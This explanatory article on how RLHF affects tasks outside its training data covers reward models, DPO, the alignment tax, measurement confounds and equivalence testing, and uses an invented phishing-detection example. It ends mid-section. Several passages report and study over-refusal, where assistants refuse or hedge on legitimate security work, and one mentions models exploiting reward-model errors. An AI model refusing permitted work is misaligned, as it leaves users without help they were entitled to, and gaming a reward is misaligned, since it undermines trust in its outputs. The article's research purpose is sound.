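# Side effects of RLHF on security work and other tasks it was not designed for

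## RLHF and what counts as a side effect

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers get high scores from the second model. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way, and the makers of other leading assistants have since used RLHF or a close relative of it. The aim is an assistant whose answers people find helpful and safe. The side effects of RLHF are the changes it causes, good or bad, in how the model performs on tasks that the people giving the judgements rarely or never saw.

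A security analyst might paste an email into an assistant and ask whether it is phishing, meaning a forged message that tries to trick the recipient into handing over a password or money. The analyst needs a verdict, perhaps with a probability and a list of the signs that support it. The assistant may judge the email correctly, judge it wrongly, refuse because the text resembles the scams its developer trained it not to write, or reply with general cautions and no verdict. Whether RLHF made any of these outcomes more likely depends on what each stage of training does.

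### From base model to assistant

Training starts with a base model, which learns only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how a base model and an assistant responded to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied the name George W. Bush, then continued with scraps of web text about internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, answered in two sentences. Given the analyst's email, a base model might well write the next message in the thread.

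Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to answer questions by training it to imitate example answers. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but all the text is now in question-and-answer form. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the model that set the standard recipe. The team hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage.

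The next stage needs preference data: pairs of answers to one prompt, with one marked as better. The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, and every two answers in a ranking make a pair. A reward model, which is a language model altered to output a single number, learns from these pairs. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of people preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for a prompt $x$ depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

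$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A reward gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred, and a gap of 3 means a 95% chance. Training fits the reward model $r_\phi$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$ averaged over the pairs, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The reward model only approximates what people want. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models trained on some of them predicted the choices of the rest about 70% of the time.

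In the reinforcement learning stage the model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues set it out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

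The first term is the expected reward, the average score of the answers $y$ that the model $\pi_\theta$ gives to prompts $x$ from the training set $\mathcal{D}$. The second term penalizes the model for differing from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence in this term is the average of $\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over answers written by $\pi_\theta$. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows the more they differ.

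The KL penalty serves several purposes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that without it, the model may exploit errors in the reward model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) adds that it keeps the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an experiment on continuing a text in a given style. The raters judged only style, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The penalty is the only part of this objective that protects qualities raters do not judge.

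The number $\beta$ sets how strong the protection is. Rafailov and colleagues show that the ideal solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, then rescales the results so they sum to one. If the reward model scores one answer half a point higher than another, the odds of the first over the second grow by a factor of about 1.6 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 150 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

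Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method for which Rafailov and colleagues derived this result, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They solve the formula for the reward, which comes out as $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards, so that quantity cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself, averaged over the preference pairs. It is easiest to read with $h(y)$ standing for $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, a number that is positive when training has made answer $y$ more likely than it was under the reference model:

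$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(h(y_w) - h(y_l))\big)\Big]$$

Each step pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down, with a stronger push where the model currently ranks the pair incorrectly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the KL constraint still enters through the reference model in the denominator of $h$.

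Researchers often use "RLHF" for all of these methods. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran most of their experiments with rejection sampling, in which the developer draws several answers to a prompt and fine-tunes the model on the one with the highest reward. They then checked their findings on PPO and DPO.

RLHF is also only one part of post-training, the further training that developers now give a base model. Lambert describes three post-training recipes that others have copied. The later two include reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which scores answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a math problem.

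| Recipe | Stages after the base model |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT | SFT on about 13,000 prompts; reward model on 33,000; reinforcement learning on 31,000 |
| Tülu 3 | SFT on about 1 million examples; preference training on about 1 million pairs; verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts |
| DeepSeek R1 | SFT on over 100,000 reasoning samples; verifiable rewards at large scale; SFT on about 800,000 samples; a final round mixing verifiable rewards with preference reward models |

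A comparison between a base model and the finished assistant therefore measures the combined effect of all the training steps in a row of this table. For DeepSeek R1, preference training is only part of the last step.

### Outside the training distribution

The average reward and the KL penalty are both computed over prompts from $\mathcal{D}$, so a kind of prompt that is missing from $\mathcal{D}$ contributes to neither. The model's answers to such prompts can still change, because every task shares the same parameters, but the objective does not measure the change. After seeing scores fall on public benchmarks, Ouyang and colleagues partly addressed this problem by adding a third term that keeps training the model to predict ordinary pretraining text.

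Here, a task is outside the training distribution when the preference data barely cover its prompts, its format or the skill it needs. Phishing detection can therefore be outside it even if pretraining included thousands of phishing emails. Of the prompts for InstructGPT's reward model, 45.6% asked for generated text such as stories, 12.4% were open questions and 11.2% asked for brainstorming. Classification made up 3.5% and extraction 1.9%, and more than 96% of the whole dataset was in English. Deciding whether an email is phishing is classification, and pulling out the suspicious link is extraction. A security tool may also require a single word or a number between 0 and 1 as output, a format that raters comparing pieces of prose would seldom have judged.

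Tasks vary in how far they are from the fine-tuning data, and RLHF does not necessarily make a model worse at the distant ones. InstructGPT could summarise code and answer questions about it, and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although such requests were very rare in its fine-tuning data. GPT-3, the base model, needed more careful prompting for the same tasks. Nobody outside the companies that make today's leading commercial models can say how far a given security task is from the preference data because, as Lambert notes, the companies have not released full details of the training.

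### The alignment tax

When a side effect is a loss, researchers call it an "alignment tax". The idea was first about development time. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, argued that an advanced AI with safe goals needs extra code and testing, so it takes longer to build. The Alignment Forum's *aligning adds time* says it would take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less, than a project that cuts every corner. The essay *pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits Yudkowsky with the idea and Paul Christiano, later a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, with making the term popular. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* uses the term broadly to cover developer time, computing power and lost performance.

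Work on language models narrowed the term to performance. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used it when they checked whether a prompt that improved a model's conduct made the model worse at writing code. Ouyang and colleagues used it for their benchmark losses. The essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates the performance tax from development costs and delay. Under its definition, there is a performance tax on a capability if the unaligned pretrained model performs at level $Z$ and the aligned model at a lower level $Z'$. The essay also proposes measuring the loss by the extra computing power the aligned model needs to get back to $Z$. If it must always draw two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%.

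Researchers measure the alignment tax against different baselines. Ouyang and colleagues report losses relative to GPT-3, so their tax includes any effect of SFT. Lin and colleagues compare the instruction-tuned model before and after RLHF, which excludes the effect of SFT. The same assistant could show a tax under one definition and none under the other, and only Lin and colleagues' comparison isolates the effect of preference training.

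The word "tax" also hides gains. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) trained an adapter, a small addition to a model, on a reward signal and then raised the strength of alignment from 0 to 2. On a Qwen2.5 7B model, the score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, rose from 56 to 61, while the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 82 to 66. (The paper describes the loss in reasoning as slight. That fits its Llama model, which lost about two points on GSM8K, better than it fits Qwen.) *pop culture alignment research and taxes* quotes Anthropic researchers who wrote of "alignment bonuses" in their larger models. The essay also gives a sceptic's objection that if RLHF provides no safety worth mentioning, a drop in a benchmark score is not a loss taken in exchange for safety, and calling it an alignment tax is a category error. The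 term "side effect" avoids that dispute and covers both gains and losses.

### Three ways to a lower score

Suppose an assistant labels 90 of 100 test emails correctly before RLHF and 75 afterwards. It may have lost some of its ability to tell phishing from ordinary mail. Lin and colleagues understand the alignment tax as this kind of loss, where a model forgets skills it learned in pretraining. If that is what happened in a given case, rewording the question will not restore the old score.

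The assistant may instead have refused to answer 15 of the emails. It could still be able to handle them correctly, but a test that counts every refusal as an error would not show this. Refusing a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal.

The assistant may instead answer in a different form or at a different threshold. A scoring program that looks for one word misses a verdict in the middle of a cautious paragraph. An assistant that calls an email phishing only when the signs are overwhelming will miss more attacks and raise fewer false alarms, even if it ranks the emails by suspicion as it did before. InstructGPT shows both shifts. Ouyang and colleagues found that it sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions. When they instructed it to reply "I have no comment" if uncertain, it leaned towards true but uninformative replies, where GPT-3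 more often stated a falsehood.

Askell and colleagues provide clear evidence that a model's score can fall without any loss of ability. They gave their models a 4,600-word prompt of example conversations, and the smaller ones did worse on language and coding tests. The weights were unchanged, so removing the prompt would restore the score. A score can also rise without a matching gain in ability. A base model that continues an email thread instead of classifying it scores zero as a phishing detector, and much of its apparent improvement after SFT may come from answering in the right form.

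There is reason to expect such changes from preference training, which Rafailov and colleagues describe as a way to select the desired behaviour from a model's much wider knowledge. For example, a coding assistant should understand common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but it should not make them in its own code. The difference between changed behaviour and a lost skill affects what an analyst has to do. A new prompt may be enough to deal with a different threshold or output format, and explaining the task may overcome a refusal, but a lost skill requires another model.

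### Refusal training and external filters

Even when refusals account for the whole drop, RLHF may not be the cause. Askell and colleagues define a harmless assistant as one that, among other things, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb. Refusal training, the part of post-training that teaches this, can happen in RLHF, when raters mark a refusal as the better answer, or in SFT, when the developer adds written refusals to the examples. A developer can also run RLHF with very little refusal training. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, even when a request was potentially harmful, and left the harder design decisions to later work.

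A prompt can have a similar effect. Askell and colleagues wrote a long prompt that contained no example of an assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet their models often avoided harmful behaviour when given it. Commercial assistants usually run with a hidden prompt from the developer.

External filters act on the text going into or out of a model without changing its weights. The older safety methods that Ouyang and colleagues list include blocking certain words during generation and steering the output with a second, usually smaller, model. Askell and colleagues note that a model of human preferences can serve either as a filter or as the reward in RLHF. The same judgements about what is harmful could therefore shape the weights in one product and filter the text in another, and the analyst with the phishing email would see the same refusal from both.

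*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* counts restrictions of this kind as a performance tax wherever they get in the way of legitimate use, and gives OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 as an example. It also cautions that the strong preference of OpenAI's customers for InstructGPT over base models does not account for content restrictions or refusals of legitimate requests. This way of counting makes sense for users, since a blocked answer is useless to them whatever blocked it, but it is too coarse for studying RLHF because it combines RLHF's effects with those of filters, hidden prompts and SFT. Researchers who have the weights can run a model without the filters and hidden prompt, and can separate RLHF from SFT if the developer has also released the model from between the two stages. Researchers who can only use a model through a company's product are testing all of these layers at once.

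## How side effects are measured

To measure a side effect of RLHF, researchers give the same tasks to two models, one with RLHF and one without, and compare the results. They can attribute a difference to RLHF only if the models and the tests are otherwise alike.

### Which models to compare

The strongest design compares two checkpoints (saved copies) of one model, from immediately before and immediately after the RLHF stage, because they share all the earlier training. Such checkpoints are publicly available for OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked these checkpoints whether a person or an AI had written a German text, and measured how well their answers separated the two kinds of text on a scale where 0 is chance. On textbook summaries, the Apertus base model scored 0.43. The score fell to −0.04 after SFT and barely moved through the reinforcement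 learning, DPO and final alignment stages that followed, so the loss came at the SFT stage rather than during RLHF. In one version of OLMo 3, however, the score on short chat messages dropped clearly only at the DPO stage, from −0.09 to −0.30.

Training data are a confound even when comparing adjacent checkpoints, because a preference stage adds new prompts and answers as well as a new objective. Even a small amount of data can have a large effect. In a separate SFT experiment, Laubrock trained OLMo 2 on the same 20,000 conversations with and without about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of who wrote a news text. The extra examples improved the model's answers on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them on chat messages. Only researchers who run the training themselves can hold the data fixed while changing the objective.

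The next best design is a same-lineage comparison, which tests two released versions of one model that differ mainly in the training stage under study. *Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared instruction-tuned models with public descendants that refuse less, using the same prompts, software, generation settings and scoring for both. Each pair shares its architecture and pretraining. The comparison can link a result to refusal behaviour, but not to RLHF as a whole, because the altered model inherits its parent's RLHF. The alteration may also have affected more than refusals, and Li and colleagues do not claim to have isolated a single cause. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared aligned and unaligned versions of models, then repeated the safety training from scratch on matched checkpoints, which comes close to a before-and-after test.

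Comparisons of different companies' models are the weakest evidence. Li and colleagues note that, besides safety training, such models can differ in architecture, size, training data, the rest of the post-training recipe, serving infrastructure and the company's filters. They kept filters out of their own study by running the models locally. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested how well 13 models told safe requests from unsafe ones under eight types of system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model). Setting the other factors aside, the identity of the model explained 91% of the variation and the type of prompt 8%. RLHF may be responsible for some of that 91%, but a comparison across companies can't show how much.

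### Prompts, precision and scoring

A well-matched pair of models can still give a misleading result if the test suits one of them better. Assistants are trained with a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, while base models have had little exposure to it. Giving both models the same plain prompt keeps the input constant, but *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) warns that this could bias the results against the assistants. Giving each model its own format changes the prompt along with the model. The template also does not always help. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that it lowered the accuracy of all six models tested on 200 mathematics questions.

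Laubrock used the same plain prompt for the main comparison and marked results obtained with chat templates as confounded. The wording of the plain prompt also affected the results. Six model families judged three collections of texts, giving 18 comparisons between a base model and its final version. The average score fell from base to final version under each of three wordings, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a fall under all three.

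Researchers often put a few worked examples in a base model's prompt, which is called few-shot prompting. According to *ListQA* (2026), without these examples researchers could not tell missing knowledge from a failure to understand the requested format. The examples only partly solve this problem. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), three examples raised the Gemma 2 9B base model's accuracy by 20 to 54 percentage points, but at most 22% of its answers had the numbered steps that the experiment needed.

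The number of worked examples in the prompt can also change the gap between a base model and its tuned version several-fold. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, gave models 20 attempts at each GSM8K problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. With eight examples, the base version of Llama 3 70B solved 95.4% and the instruction-tuned version 91.5%. With no examples, the base version led by almost 33 points. Munjal and colleagues used a different sampling method for the base models, so instruction tuning may not explain the whole gap, and they make no claim about which part of post-training is responsible.

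Numerical precision is another confound. To save memory, researchers often quantise a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. If they run the later checkpoint at 4 bits and the earlier one at 16, the difference between their scores includes any damage from rounding. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, measured how strongly a DPO-trained model favoured the preferred answers in its training data over the rejected ones. On some of the data, this preference was 3.4 times larger with 4-bit weights than with unquantised ones.

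Test scores can depend as much on the scoring rules as on the models. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the filter that extracts the final answer from a model's output, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 23% to 57% on the same outputs. When Munjal and colleagues switched graders on another mathematics test, the gap between two versions of Qwen3 14B shrank from 10.8 points to 0.8. Yuan traced an apparent collapse in one skill to a scorer that required an exact match.

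### Coverage, answer quality and end-to-end utility

Refusals, garbled replies and wrong verdicts all lower a model's score, and Li and colleagues use three measures to separate their effects. Coverage, $C$, is the share of prompts that get a usable answer, which excludes refusals and malformed output. Answer quality, $Q$, is how correct the usable answers are. End-to-end utility, $U = C \times Q$, is the average quality of all responses, with unusable ones counted as zero. A model that gives usable answers to 80% of prompts and gets 90% of those right has a utility of 72%. A model that answers 90% and gets 80% right has the same utility, but it loses more to wrong answers than to unusable ones, while the first model loses more to unusable answers.

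The following example is invented. An analyst gives a model 1,000 emails, of which 100 are phishing, once before RLHF and once after it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails the model declines to judge | 0 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Phishing emails it flags | 80 of 100 | 72 of the other 80 |
| Honest emails it flags | 45 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Recall among answered emails | 80% | 90% |
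| Recall end to end | 80% | 72% |
| Precision | 64% | 44% |
| Sensitivity $d'$ (answered emails) | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Criterion $c$ (answered emails) | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Recall is the share of phishing emails that the model flags, and precision is the share of flagged emails that are phishing. An analyst needs a verdict on every email, so refusals count as misses and recall is 72%. A developer who left out the refusals could truthfully report that recall had risen to 90%. Precision falls mainly because the model flags twice as many legitimate emails as before. The size of the fall depends on the share of emails that are phishing. If half were, the same rates of flagging and refusing would lower precision from 94% to 88%.

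### Sensitivity and threshold

The last two rows of the table come from signal detection theory, which separates how well a judge can tell two things apart from how readily the judge says yes. Gupta and Tanwisuth apply it to refusals, but the formulas work equally well for flagged emails. With $H$ for the share of phishing emails the model flags and $F$ for the share of honest emails it flags,

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

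The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.9)$ is 1.28. The measures $d'$ and $c$ assume that the model assigns each email a level of suspicion. Honest emails cluster around one average and phishing emails around a higher one, and $d'$ is the distance between these averages in standard deviations. The criterion $c$ is the position of the threshold for flagging, where 0 is the midpoint between the averages and a positive number means the model tends not to flag.

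Before RLHF, $d'$ is $0.842 + 1.645 = 2.49$, and afterwards it is $1.282 + 1.282 = 2.56$, so the model separates the emails it answers about as well as before. The threshold has moved from 0.40 to 0, and the model now refuses some emails, which it did not do before.

This calculation assumes that the 20 emails the model declined were as hard as the rest. If it had answered them, $d'$ could have been anywhere from 1.9, if it missed every one, to 2.7, if it caught every one. A scoring program that counts each refusal as an answer of "honest" also produces 1.9, with a criterion of 0.35. Its user would conclude that the model had lost ability and kept almost the same threshold, the reverse of what the answered emails suggest.

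The formulas also assume that suspicion varies as much among honest emails as among phishing emails. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) tested the equal-spread assumption on a different task, separating correct answers from incorrect ones, and it failed for every model. The ratio of the two spreads, which should be 1, was 0.77 to 0.87 for the base model and 0.52 to 0.63 for instruction-tuned models. With a ratio of 0.6, moving the threshold until false alarms double from 5% to 10% would lower $d'$ from 2.5 to 2.3 with no change in ability. A small change in $d'$ is therefore weak evidence of a change in ability unless researchers measure at several thresholds.

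A shift in $c$ can come from a bias toward one answer word instead of caution about phishing. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) tests for this by reversing the coding of the answers and running the test again. Swapping the meanings of "yes" and "no" leaves a true threshold in place, but a bias toward "no" pushes the criterion in opposite directions under the two codings. For four of the 16 models tested, word bias explained nearly all of the apparent caution. An analyst could check for this bias by asking both "Is this email phishing?" and "Is this email honest?"

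### Scoring token probabilities

Researchers who can read a model's token probabilities do not need a threshold. They give the model an email and a question, and compare the probabilities of two possible next words:

$$s = \log P(\text{“phishing”}) - \log P(\text{“honest”})$$

They then rank the emails by $s$. The usual summary is the AUC, the chance that a random phishing email scores higher than a random honest one. It converts to sensitivity by $d' = \sqrt{2}\, z(\text{AUC})$, so a $d'$ of 2.5 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.96. If training adds the same amount to every email's score, the model flags more emails but their ranking stays the same. Because the model writes no text, refusals and long cautious paragraphs do not affect the result.

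Laubrock scored the authorship judgements using the probabilities of the answers, adding up those for different spellings and averaging over both orders of the answer options. In 23 of 36 conditions the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, so accuracy would have been almost useless as a measure. The scores still ranked the texts, but in many cases human texts scored higher for "AI" than AI texts did, a reversal that a shift in threshold cannot produce.

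Token probabilities solve only part of the problem. A model may put little probability on either answer word, and Laubrock excluded conditions where that probability was below 30% from the statistical comparisons. For models that normally reason before they answer, Laubrock supplied an empty reasoning section, so the scores reflect judgements made without reasoning. The method also doesn't measure how often a model will answer. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that when the answer options were removed, models refused many hazardous questions they had answered correctly in multiple-choice form. A model could rank phishing emails very well by this method and still refuse to discuss them with an analyst.

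### Showing that an ability survived

A common mistake among researchers who want to show that RLHF left an ability intact is to run an ordinary significance test and report "no significant difference". Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, point out that this result can mean either that there is no difference worth caring about or that the study was too small or too noisy to detect one. A test with 20 emails would seldom find a significant loss even if the loss were large.

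An equivalence test starts from the assumption that RLHF changed an ability by enough to matter, and checks whether the data reject it. The researchers first choose a margin $m$, the smallest change that would matter. They then run two one-sided tests (TOST), one against the hypothesis that the ability fell by $m$ or more and one against the hypothesis that it rose by $m$ or more. If the data reject both, the researchers conclude that the change is smaller than $m$. With the usual 5% error rate for each test, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the change lies between $-m$ and $+m$.

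*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the possible outcomes when researchers test for both a difference and equivalence. Suppose the equivalence margin is 2 points of accuracy. A 90% interval from −1 to +1 shows equivalence. An interval from −6 to +4 is inconclusive, although many papers would report it as "no difference". An interval from −1.5 to −0.5 shows a real loss too small to matter, and one from −8 to −4 shows a loss large enough to matter.

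Yuan used a margin of 5 points to test a DPO-trained model on writing structured commands for software tools. Accuracy fell by 3.5 points. The interval based on variation between eight training runs was −4.6 to −2.5, which is inside the margin. The interval based on variation between test questions was −5.3 to −2.0, which extends past it. The model failed the test because Yuan's plan required both intervals to be inside the margin. A researcher with only one training run cannot calculate the first interval.

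Researchers have to set the margin before they have the data. Tomek and colleagues advise choosing it by the consequences of acting on the result, so a company that filters millions of emails may need a narrower margin than a small office. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) instead computes margins from its results, and states that they only rule out larger effects and do not establish equivalence. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found that none had stated a numerical margin in advance.

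Narrow margins need large tests. If $p_d$ is the share of questions on which exactly one of the two models is right, Singh's formula for the number of questions is

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2$$

Singh found a median $p_d$ of 12% between original and compressed models. With that value, the formula gives 1,855 questions for a margin of 2 points, which is probably too few. The formula is meant to give an 80% chance of showing equivalence when there is no true difference, but both one-sided tests have to succeed, so the actual chance is about 60%. Lakens's formula corrects for this by replacing 0.842 with 1.282, which raises the number to about 2,570.

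The invented phishing test is too small to show firmly that sensitivity ($d'$) stayed the same. If the two runs are treated as independent samples, the 90% interval for the change in $d'$ is roughly −0.3 to +0.5. The data suggest that sensitivity hardly changed, but an equivalence test would support that conclusion only if it counted changes of up to about 0.5 as negligible.

Similar averages can also hide changes in individual answers. In one of Singh's comparisons, two compressed versions of the same model differed by only 0.6 points on GSM8K, but 9.1% of the problems were solved only by the first version and 8.5% only by the second. A model that passes an equivalence test may therefore still miss a type of phishing email it used to catch.

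### Is the alignment tax a product of the score?

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that the alignment tax is "an artifact, not a price", because the usual way of scoring safety creates the trade-off it appears to measure. They are writing about agents, models that take actions such as deleting records, but the objection applies more widely. The usual score gives a model one point for refusing a malicious request and one point for complying with a benign one. Li and Zhao argue that this score uses refusal alone to measure both resistance to attack and competence at the task, so a model that refuses more often looks both safer and less competent.

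In the phishing example all 1,000 requests are benign, so the model scores 100% before RLHF and 98% after. The 2-point drop comes entirely from the 20 refusals, which do not show whether the model could have recognised those emails. Li and Zhao are therefore right here that it would be a mistake to read the drop as lost competence. But the score leaves out the 45 extra false alarms. The analyst now has to open 162 flagged emails to find 72 phishing attempts, where 125 used to yield 80. The precision figures reflect this extra work without any refusal score. In this example RLHF made the model less useful, with little sign that it reduced the model's ability.

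Their claim that the score forces a trade-off is too strong, since a model that refused every malicious request and answered every benign one would get full marks. The trade-off arises when a model cannot fully tell the two apart, because moving its threshold then reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Gupta and Tanwisuth observed this in all 13 of their models, which refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering. The average criterion was 0.30 for the refusal prompts and 0.55 for the answering prompts, while prompt type had a much smaller effect on $d'$.

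Studies that separate refusals from other failures still find losses. *Who Pays More for Safety?* reports that refusals alone do not explain the drop in usefulness between unaligned and aligned models. Li and Zhao themselves cite research in which models trained to resist attacks cut their reasoning short on benign tasks even when they did not refuse. Errors in labelling refusals can inflate the tax, but the inflation was modest in the one case where researchers measured it. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of cultural knowledge in 26 models, found that 36.5% of the responses its automated judge had labelled as refusals were probably real answers. Correcting the labels reduced the average tax from 7.3 points to 6.2, and 19 of the 26 models still showed a tax.

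## Benchmarks, calibration and variety of answers before and after RLHF

The first measurements of models before and after RLHF date from 2022 and 2023. Those models were far weaker than today's, so their scores are out of date, but later researchers still use many of the same tests and debate the same remedies. The tests cover reading, translation, general knowledge, mathematics and code. None is a security task, though security analysts rely on some of the same skills, such as finding a fact in a long text.

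### InstructGPT and the pretraining mix

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT with plain RLHF, its scores fell below GPT-3's on several public datasets. Ouyang and colleagues name SQuAD (questions about a passage), DROP (questions about a passage that also require counting or arithmetic), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text), and WMT 2015 (French-to-English translation).

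To limit the losses, the team added a term to the RLHF objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

The first part is the usual reward minus the KL penalty. The new part is the average log-probability that the model gives to text from its pretraining data, and $\gamma$ sets its weight.

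The new term reduced the performance losses on every dataset and raised the model's score above GPT-3's on HellaSwag. The model still scored below GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD 2.0 and translation. OpenAI's contractors liked its answers about as much as those of the version without the new term.

OpenAI also tried raising $\beta$ to hold the model closer to its starting point. This reduced the reward a lot, and the DROP and SQuAD scores never fully recovered. Measuring the KL penalty against GPT-3 instead of the SFT model gave similar results. The penalty probably failed to restore the scores because it compares the two models only on customers' prompts, while pretraining text also exercises skills that those prompts seldom require.

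The same training also brought gains that the public datasets did not show. On customers' tasks that depend on a supplied text, such as summarising it, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues point out that classification and question answering, which are common in public datasets because they are easy to score, accounted for only about 18% of what customers used the models for. This suggests that the benchmark losses were less worrying for a typical customer in 2022 than for a security team, whose work includes a good deal of classification.

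### Losses in small models, gains in large ones

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reported a different pattern at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained models of several sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, and averaged accuracy over seven tests, including MMLU (a large set of multiple-choice exam questions), HellaSwag, two sets of science questions and the trivia test TriviaQA. RLHF lowered the scores of the small models, a loss Bai and colleagues call severe. After RLHF, the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about as well as before when it did. These larger models beat their base versions on every test except TriviaQA.

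If the advantage of RLHF disappears when the base model is given worked examples, much of that advantage probably came from understanding the request better, and RLHF probably changed little of what the model knew.

Anthropic also ran RLHF on models already fine-tuned on Python code. Their scores on HumanEval, a programming test, went up even though the human feedback concerned ordinary conversation. Bai and colleagues again attribute the gain to better instruction following. They made a similar claim about summarisation, but there they tested the reward model's accuracy on mixed data, not a finished assistant's summaries.

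Size alone doesn't explain why Anthropic's results were better than OpenAI's, because OpenAI's models went up to 175 billion parameters. Anthropic used no separate SFT stage and no pretraining mix, so its large models kept their scores without the remedy OpenAI needed. The choice of tests may matter more. Of the four datasets on which InstructGPT scored worse, Bai and colleagues' average included only HellaSwag, where OpenAI's remedy fully reversed the drop. Their seven tests included no translation and no equivalent of SQuAD or DROP, so their evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that RLHF has "essentially no cost" for large models.

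They warned that researchers who study only small models could reach wrong conclusions about large ones, and this warning has held up better. Many of the controlled studies of RLHF's side effects use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, because universities can afford to train them.

### Loss grows with reward

Lin and colleagues tracked performance throughout training, not just at the start and end. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA, a 3-billion-parameter model, on conversations, then raised its reward step by step using Anthropic's preference data. Performance on translation and reading comprehension fell steadily as the reward rose. Common-sense question answering improved at first, then declined. A before-and-after comparison could therefore show a gain, no change or a loss on the common-sense questions, depending on when the developer stopped training.

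Bai and colleagues' measurements give a reason to expect the later stages to do more damage. For much of training, they found that the reward gained was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

$$\Delta r \approx k\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

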